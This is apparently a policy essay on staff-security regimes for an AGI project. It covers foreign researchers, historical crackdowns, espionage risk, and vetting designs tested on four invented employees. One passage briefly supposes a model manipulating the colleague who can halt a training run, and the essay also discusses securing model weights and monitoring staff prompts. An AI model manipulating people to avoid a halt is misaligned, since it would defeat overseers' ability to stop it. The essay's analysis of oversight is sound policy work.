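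There is no public evidence that anyone left Anthropic over this, and two weeks is too short a time to test it. But a foreign researcher comparing job offers now knows that the government can take away her main working tool in an afternoon, without making any finding about her. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had already considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, and dropped the idea from the June executive order only after the industry objected.

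Pressure to exclude foreigners has also come from the Pentagon and the Senate. In March a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, listed Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China among the department's concerns about the company. In June Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the Energy Secretary to limit Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, which had recorded more than 5,000 visits by them in the 2025 fiscal year (IANS, 2026, *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny*). Any limit they win would also apply to a government AGI project at one of those laboratories. After the FBI arrested OpenAI's Saudi engineer in October, the company's employees discussed whether the administration would press it to stop hiring foreigners, Slashdot reports.

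### What earlier crackdowns did to recruitment

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted academics for not disclosing Chinese funding or appointments. Several of those cases failed, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022.

Yu Xie and colleagues examined its effects in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), using a survey that the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran between December 2021 and March 2022. The 1,304 respondents were scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, which is probably the survey's closest equivalent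 to refusing a job on a government project.

Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientists' papers to track departures. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who switched from an American affiliation to one abroad rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and it rose faster after 2018.

The initiative probably frightened people, but it is less clear that it drove them out. The survey was done only once, so it cannot show how many respondents would have considered leaving in 2017, and people with strong feelings may have been more willing to answer. Those who felt unsafe mentioned anti-Asian violence nearly as often as government investigations. The rise in departures also coincided with the pandemic, new visa restrictions and growing research budgets in China.

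Ruixue Jia and colleagues found better evidence of cause and effect in a related crackdown by the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. They compared scientists who had collaborators in China with similar scientists who had collaborators in other foreign countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the scientific output of the first group fell relative to that of the second. The study provides little evidence about who left, however, because it measured output.

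Carnegie's follow-up of AI researchers gives some reason to doubt predictions of an exodus, since 87 of the 100 stayed through the whole initiative. But nobody had asked most of them to give up foreign travel or report their friendships, so they may be less tolerant of a closed project's terms. The follow-up also differs from the survey in recording what people did rather than what they had considered.

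The case of Wen Ho Lee is more similar to that of a closed project because it happened inside a weapons laboratory. Lee, an American citizen from Taiwan, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999 during an investigation into whether China had obtained an American warhead design. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts over his copying of weapons files, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him.

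Two Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories. The New York Times reported in July 2000 that Asian and Asian American scientists were avoiding jobs there, above all at Los Alamos. The reasons they gave suggest that the Wen Ho Lee case contributed. But other things were also discouraging applicants or reducing openings: the Energy Department was introducing polygraphs, Congress had just cut a research fund that paid for many of the laboratories' junior scientists, and technology companies were hiring heavily. The case probably reduced applications, but nobody can separate its effect from the others.

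Critics of strict security most often cite Tsien Hsue-shen, a Chinese rocket scientist who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and did secret work for the American military during World War II. In June 1950 the government revoked his clearance because it believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Within weeks he was preparing to return to China. Officials seized his papers, briefly jailed him and kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. Dan Kimball, a former Navy Secretary, called the government's treatment of Tsien "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Tsien left in September 1955 and began organizing China's missile program the next year.

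Losing his clearance quite likely made Tsien leave when he did, given the order of events, although he also had an aging father in China and might have returned later anyway. The argument that the United States gave China its missiles is much weaker, because the Soviet Union supplied missiles and training in the late 1950s, and Tsien's American secrets were at least five years old by then. His case shows that one departure can matter a great deal, but we can't estimate from it how often a researcher who loses access will go on to work for a rival.

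### The wartime émigrés

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that a project can have strict security and still recruit foreigners. Enrico Fermi came from Italy, Hans Bethe from Germany, and Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller from Hungary. A 1940 Army intelligence report advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work and described Szilard, a Jewish refugee from the Nazis, as pro-German. For most of 1942, while Fermi was leading the work on the first nuclear reactor, he was legally an enemy alien and needed permission to travel between cities. General Groves wanted everyone in the British group to be a British subject, but he made an exception to let Joseph Rotblat join while still a Polish citizen.

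Some Americans were harder to recruit on the Army's terms. The original plan for Los Alamos was to make the scientists Army officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected that research would suffer under military discipline. In response, Groves agreed to start with a civilian laboratory and make it military later, but never did. Bacher then joined, on the understanding that he would resign the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at a radar laboratory in Massachusetts and served only as an adviser.

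Several conditions made the remaining restrictions easier to accept. The refugees knew what a German victory would mean, and many feared that Germany would get the bomb first. A physicist who refused would probably have done other secret war work or faced the draft, so refusing would not have brought much freedom. People also expected to go home when the war ended, and most of the senior scientists left Los Alamos within months of Japan's surrender.

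AI researchers today have better alternatives to joining such a project than the Manhattan Project's scientists had. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The competition with China also has no expected end date, and a researcher who grew up in Shanghai may not see China as Fermi's colleagues saw Hitler's Germany. A war would change some of this, as would a state takeover of the computing power, which would leave researchers few other places in America to do the same work. But people who still refused could go abroad, unless the project copied China's travel limits.

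Estimates of how many researchers would refuse the terms are mostly guesswork. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, so most of the signers never had to decide whether to leave. The episode suggests that far more people object than resign, and that employers give way before they learn how many would resign.

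### Family ties and state pressure

The strongest opponents of open recruitment think espionage is a greater danger than lost talent. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI, write that a large fraction of the leading researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. They add that the Chinese Communist Party is known to use people with family, financial or other ties to mainland China as sources, including American citizens. A researcher's loyalty offers limited protection, because an intelligence officer can tell a loyal woman that her brother in Hangzhou will keep his job if she answers a few questions.

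Harris and Harris also answer the claim that exclusion would make the United States lose its lead. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, so until someone secures them "there is no lead for us to lose". If that is right, a faster project speeds up China too, and a slower one that kept its secrets might do better.

The danger of coercion through relatives abroad is real, and the clearance guidelines treat it as a separate concern, but it is unclear how common it is. The report draws on more than 100 interviews, many of them anonymous, and some of its evidence is secondhand, such as a researcher's account of a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented public case, but he seems to have acted out of ambition, not because anyone threatened his family. The wartime émigrés also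 had relatives within the enemy's reach, including Rotblat's wife in Poland, but Germany did not know who worked at Los Alamos, whereas anyone can look up where an AI researcher works.

Suppose a hypothetical project has 2,000 staff, of whom 600 have close ties to China. Each of the 600 is five times as likely as a colleague to be a spy, and the project would have two spies on average. Replacing all 600 with people who have no such ties would cut the average to about 0.9 and raise the chance of having no spy from 14% to 40%. That is a considerable benefit, but it would mean removing about 440 loyal researchers for each spy. A foreign service would also respond by recruiting people without those ties. It would have plenty of candidates, since Herbig found that most American spies were born in the United States.

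Even if foreign governments can pressure staff through relatives abroad, a simple citizenship rule is a poor safeguard. It would exclude a Canadian with no relatives in China and admit an American whose parents live in Shanghai. Checking each person's actual contacts, as graded vetting plans propose, would better identify who is open to pressure.

Broadly excluding Chinese researchers would also help China recruit them. Simon (2026) argues that restrictions on Chinese students and researchers risk weakening America's supply of talent more than they hurt China. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every researcher in China who had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China is offering scientists new visas and generous grants to change that.

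### Whether AI will shrink the staff

All these losses matter less if a project needs fewer people. Insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was writing as much as half of the code at their laboratory by February 2025, and that they expected 75% by the end of that year. Models have improved a great deal since. If AI agents did nine-tenths of the work, a project might need 200 people instead of 2,000. If its rules excluded 30% of candidates regardless of ability, it would have to go down to about the 2,857th-best candidate in the field to fill 2,000 jobs, but only to about the 286th to fill 200.

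The project would still lose 60 of the best 200, and those losses could hurt more than before. Agents can write code and run experiments, but for now people decide which experiments are worth the computing power and whether to trust a surprising result. If each researcher directs hundreds of agents, a somewhat better researcher may make a much larger difference. A researcher who joins a rival can direct agents there too.

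The people now automating AI research include both citizens and foreigners. A project that excluded the foreigners at the start would slow down the automation that was supposed to let it manage without them. If it waited until the automation was finished, it would need them less, but they would already know the methods it wanted to protect.

A small staff is easier to vet, and the project could spend much more on checking and paying each person. But each person would probably have access to more of the work, and there would be fewer people to notice, or refuse to help, if the project's leaders were training a model to serve themselves.

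## Four designs for a staff-security regime, tested on the same cases

Proposals for protecting an AGI project combine vetting, monitoring and secrecy in different amounts, but few cover what would happen to a particular employee. Testing the designs on four invented people makes the differences easier to see. None of these people has given anything to a rival, but the security office can't know that.

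- Lin works on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training a model. She was born in Chengdu, is still a Chinese citizen, has a green card, and visits her parents every year.
- Marcus is a safety researcher whose job includes briefing an outside evaluator. In one briefing he explained how engineers had trained a model, because the evaluator could not make sense of a test result otherwise. His managers later said this detail was off limits.
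- Priya, an engineer, signed a public letter asking the government to slow automated AI research. The letter contained no secrets.
- Carol administers the servers that hold the model weights. She owes $140,000 for her son's medical treatment, has fallen behind on the payments, and has told nobody at work.

Marcus, Priya and Carol are American citizens.

### Full clearance and isolation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for strict government security in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and he thought only the government had the authority and experience to prevent this. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its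 top priority. The expert thought getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

Aschenbrenner wants all researchers to work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a secure room built to prevent eavesdropping. They would need clearances and face "extreme" vetting, constant monitoring and rigid limits on what each person knows. More than one person would have to approve any code before it ran, and leakers could go to prison. He also calls for regular "integrity testing" but doesn't explain it. Police forces use the term for staged temptations, such as a planted wallet. He lists "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" as well, without making clear whether he means leaving the country or leaving the job.

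Harris and Harris would have investigators ask where a person's relatives live and where the person has traveled, then verify the answers. Staff might have to hand over their personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris consider the ordinary Top Secret process too slow and too shallow. They note that it does not cover the dark web, foreign-language sources or the advertising identifiers that companies use to track phones. They still want to hire foreigners by greatly expanding Limited Access Authorization, the exception that lets a non-citizen see particular classified information. They also propose an executive order that would let laboratories dismiss people because of the checks without facing wrongful-termination lawsuits.

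### A government or allied project with safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make an AGI project safer once the US government controls it. She assumes that staff have clearances but does not set rules for granting or revoking them. Her provisions mostly protect people who raise safety concerns. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would try to resolve technical disputes, as panels at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do. An employee who lost could appeal.

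Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent danger could also halt a training run through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so the model could not manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board created by Congress would make the final decision.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power. Honest mistakes would also waste time. If each of 2,000 staff wrongly halted the main training run for an hour once every five years, the project would lose 400 hours a year, about 4.6% of its time. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for a way to stop a dangerous model quickly, though restarting a run might take longer than the halt itself.

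Belfield would put the work in a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The computing clusters would be on American soil, and American security agencies would vet the staff. Judging by existing government facilities, he thinks staff might need to be citizens, or even native-born, and have no close friends or family in hostile states. They might also have to answer questions about their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, ask permission to attend conferences abroad, and work in cramped rooms without windows or personal phones. He expects these conditions to severely harm recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

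Belfield also worries that secrecy harms judgment. He partly blames it for the American "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares of the Cold War, which encouraged an arms race. He proposes a culture of internal debate, strong whistleblower protection, and oversight by Congress and the courts. He ranks a purely national project first for security, an allied one second and a private one last, but he accepts the allied project's somewhat weaker secrecy in exchange for partners who can object or withdraw.

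### Graded vetting inside companies

Under a proposal in Just Security, AI companies would keep their foreign researchers by matching each person's checks to what that person can access. Chipmakers and defense contractors already do this through "technology control plans", written procedures for who may see controlled technology. For most employees, an AI company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would answer questions about travel, continuing contacts and financial ties to certain countries. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, including a review of their debts. The company would also log staff prompts and the models' responses.

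The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five levels. At the top two levels, investigators interview employees and their references. Staff with the most access accept restrictions on where they work afterward, and the company can suspend anyone's access when warning signs appear. The SL5 Task Force is developing two ways to vet staff, one through a formal government partnership and the other through the companies' own levels.

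Under the company version, staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. If an employee becomes disloyal at a random moment, the next check is on average nine months away at the lowest level and six and a half months away at the highest. That difference is small given how much more access the highest level has, so the design has to rely mainly on monitoring between checks.

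### Several projects instead of one

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that combining Western AGI development into one project is probably a mistake, because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. The government could help secure several projects instead. Forethought accepts that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but expects the project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it were big enough, it might also give attackers more people and buildings to target than several smaller projects would. Forethought calls its conclusion a best guess, and says it could be wrong if the government can secure one project well enough but not several. The essay has no provisions for staff.

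Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, but finds them useful for drawing attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that other people may later use to harm millions. The danger exists in private companies as well as in a state project, so having several companies does not remove it unless somebody can overrule the people who run them. An opinion piece in Common Dreams rejects a second Manhattan Project because the first brought the world close to annihilation and another might cause it. The piece also argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent, which fairly describes what happened to Szilard's petition.

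Staff controls would remain even without a single project. Forethought suggests that the government might require strong security at every company, which would probably include vetting. The main difference for staff is that someone rejected by one company could apply to another. This protection would largely disappear if every company relied on the same government check.

### What happens to the four people

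Most of the outcomes below are inferences, since the proposals rarely address cases like these. The last column gives the outcomes if companies keep roughly their current rules.

| | Full clearance and isolation | Government or allied project with safeguards | Graded vetting in companies | Several projects, present rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Cannot work on pretraining unless the president changes the clearance rules; closely watched if admitted | Probably excluded from the core project | Probably admitted after a review of her contacts, then watched | Admitted; can apply to rivals |
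| Marcus | Dismissed, and perhaps prosecuted | May brief cleared reviewers, but risks dismissal for telling an outsider | Depends on company policy; may be dismissed | May be dismissed, but can work for a rival |
| Priya | Silenced, or dismissed for signing | Can raise safety concerns inside; may not sign publicly | Stays, but may be watched more closely | Can sign, at some risk to her job |
| Carol | Loses access to the weights, or her clearance | Loses access to the weights, or her clearance | Keeps a job under closer supervision, perhaps away from the weights | Probably unnoticed |
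| Who can appeal | Cleared staff, under government rules; private staff may have no appeal | Cleared staff, under government rules, plus anyone with a technical safety dispute | No general right of appeal | No general right of appeal |

Lin's parents count against her under almost any serious check. A larger Limited Access Authorization program would not help her much by itself, because the present rule would still limit her to information that the United States could release to China. If she became a citizen, her parents would still live in Chengdu. Just Security's recommendation that officials judge contacts and conduct instead of nationality is meant for people like her. Ordinary export rules also require no license for her, because she has a green card. But questions about regular travel and continuing contacts would flag her yearly visits, and Just Security does not say how much contact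 is too much.

Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, Lin would need an escort in the secure research areas unless she reached the highest level. The draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens. Hastings-Woodhouse would at least leave some related work open to people with lower clearances. She wants a separate team, perhaps with foreign partners, to develop ways to check that countries obey AI treaties. That work would use little of what Lin knows about pretraining.

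Marcus's case resembles what happened to Aschenbrenner himself. Harris and Harris report that OpenAI fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. Aschenbrenner has said that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he sent to three outside researchers for comment. Under the regime he recommends, an employee who did the same with classified material could go to prison.

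Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would remove much of Marcus's difficulty by moving the evaluators inside the project. He could tell its auditors and risk-monitoring team everything, including how engineers trained the model, but outsiders could not easily find out whether those reviewers had acted on what he told them. Graded vetting does little to solve his problem, because it determines who may receive information inside the company, not what he may tell an evaluator. California's SB 53 would not protect the briefing either, since it covers reports to officials and certain colleagues.

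Hastings-Woodhouse's project would let Priya halt a training run but might forbid her to sign a letter saying that the country should slow down. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, so it would consider a complaint that the next model is unsafe but might not consider a complaint that racing China is a mistake.

Graded vetting could lead to closer monitoring of Priya, even though it looks kinder to her. Thiergart and colleagues build on a US government catalog of security controls, which treats "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" as a possible warning sign of an insider threat. The catalog also tells organizations to involve lawyers and a privacy official, but a manager annoyed by Priya's letter could still easily describe her as disgruntled.

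Carol's case is the strongest argument for staff controls. Her debt makes her a security risk without making her disloyal, she has access to the most valuable file in the project, and an ordinary commercial background check would probably miss the problem. Dismissing her would still be a poor response, because other employees in debt would learn to hide it.

Requiring a second person for sensitive operations would protect the weights better. If one administrator in 100 would sell them, the chance that two chosen independently both would is one in 10,000. The real risk is higher because colleagues can recruit each other, so the government catalog suggests rotating people through these duties. With a two-person rule in place, the project could help Carol arrange a repayment plan and keep her on staff.

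### What really divides the designs

Part of the disagreement is about how much is leaking. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that America would do better to keep its secrets and work at 90% of its present speed than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. This is right if those are the choices, but he has picked the two extremes. Let *s* be the speed of research under the controls, as a share of its normal speed. Let *L*₀ be the share of results that leak without the controls, and *L*₁ the share that leaks despite them. The controls then increase the flow of results that the rival does not get if

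$$s(1-L_1) > 1-L_0$$

With Aschenbrenner's figures, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is zero. If half of the results leak without controls and 30% leak with them, a 10% slowdown is still worthwhile, since 0.63 is more than 0.5, but a 30% slowdown is not, since the left side falls to 0.49. The formula leaves out the rival's own discoveries and any safety benefit from going slower. Nobody has measured the three quantities, so people who reason the same way can reach opposite conclusions. Harris and Harris put *L*₀ close to one for training methods, because they assume China already knows all the algorithmic secrets of every American AI laboratory. Someone who thinks most methods become public within a few months anyway would expect *L*₁ to be high as well, and would accept much less disruption.

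The designs also differ in how far they trust the state with the files. Aschenbrenner cites foreign spies' theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government, yet he wants the same government to guard the project. He concedes that its record is imperfect but argues that nobody else has the necessary expertise. This argument is reasonable for guarding data centers but weaker for collecting more private information about researchers. The phone data and advertising identifiers that Harris and Harris want to add would make the files more useful to a thief.

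Officials could also misuse the files without any theft, as Oppenheimer's enemies did. Leaving sensitive findings with the government, as Just Security suggests, would stop a company's managers from browsing a critic's file, but it would not protect the critic from hostile officials. Forethought says it has not seen a convincing account of what would make a single project obey its checks once it was very powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse's board has legal authority, which is better than a promise, but the Congress that created it could also weaken it.

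The third disagreement is about whether the limits would ever end. The proposals give far more attention to starting controls than to lifting them. The task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, for example, has a target for how quickly companies could activate SL5. The Manhattan Project's staff could expect most restrictions on their daily lives to end with the war, although Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in 1946. An AGI project has no comparable end point, because success would give it more to protect. People who expect the controls to last a few years can reasonably accept restrictions that would be intolerable for a whole career.

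### Safeguards and what they give up

With a fixed end date, each restriction would lapse unless an outside body renewed it for a stated reason. American rules normally set a declassification date for ordinary classified documents, but not for Restricted Data. If a training method loses half its value every six months, only about 6% remains after two years. A two-year ban on discussing the method or using it elsewhere would therefore protect most of its value.

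The project would give up some protection for secrets that stay sensitive for a long time. The weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon may be dangerous for decades, and a rival could work out the project's direction by comparing several results whose restrictions have expired. Exceptions for such cases are sensible, but officials who lose nothing by renewing a restriction will tend to renew it. The project could discourage this by paying former employees their full salary for as long as it keeps them from working in their field.

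An independent appeal board would have to hear disputes over access, which Hastings-Woodhouse's safety panels would not do. Congress could copy the appointment rules she recommends for her project's board, which are those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. But if the president can dismiss members at will, they will be independent only as long as the president allows it.

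Appeals also take time and expose secrets to more people. In the earlier example of a project with 2,000 staff, a strict polygraph screen failed about 320 innocent people. If each of them appealed and a three-person panel spent five working days on each case, the appeals would take 1,600 panel-days. Finishing within a month of 20 working days would require 80 panels, or 240 people with clearances. A project that investigated more selectively and removed 20 people a year would need only one panel for 100 days a year. Prompt appeals are therefore hard to combine with mass screening. To provide them, the project would have to flag fewer people and accept that it might miss a spy whom a harsher screen would have caught.

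A ban on weighing policy opinions would stop officials from considering a person's views on AI policy when deciding on access, whether the person expressed them in a meeting or a public letter. Officials could still consider a stated plan to leak or sabotage. The project would give up a weak clue that might have exposed Fuchs or Hall.

The ban would be hard to enforce, because an official who disliked Priya's letter could search her file for an unreported trip and remove her for that. So the rule would also have to cover the decision to open a file. The security office could record its reason for every review, and reviews of anyone who had publicly criticized the project in the past year could require approval from an official outside it. A spy could sign a critical letter to gain some extra protection, but the risk is small if approval takes a few days and the project can still suspend anyone's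 access at once when its software detects them copying files.
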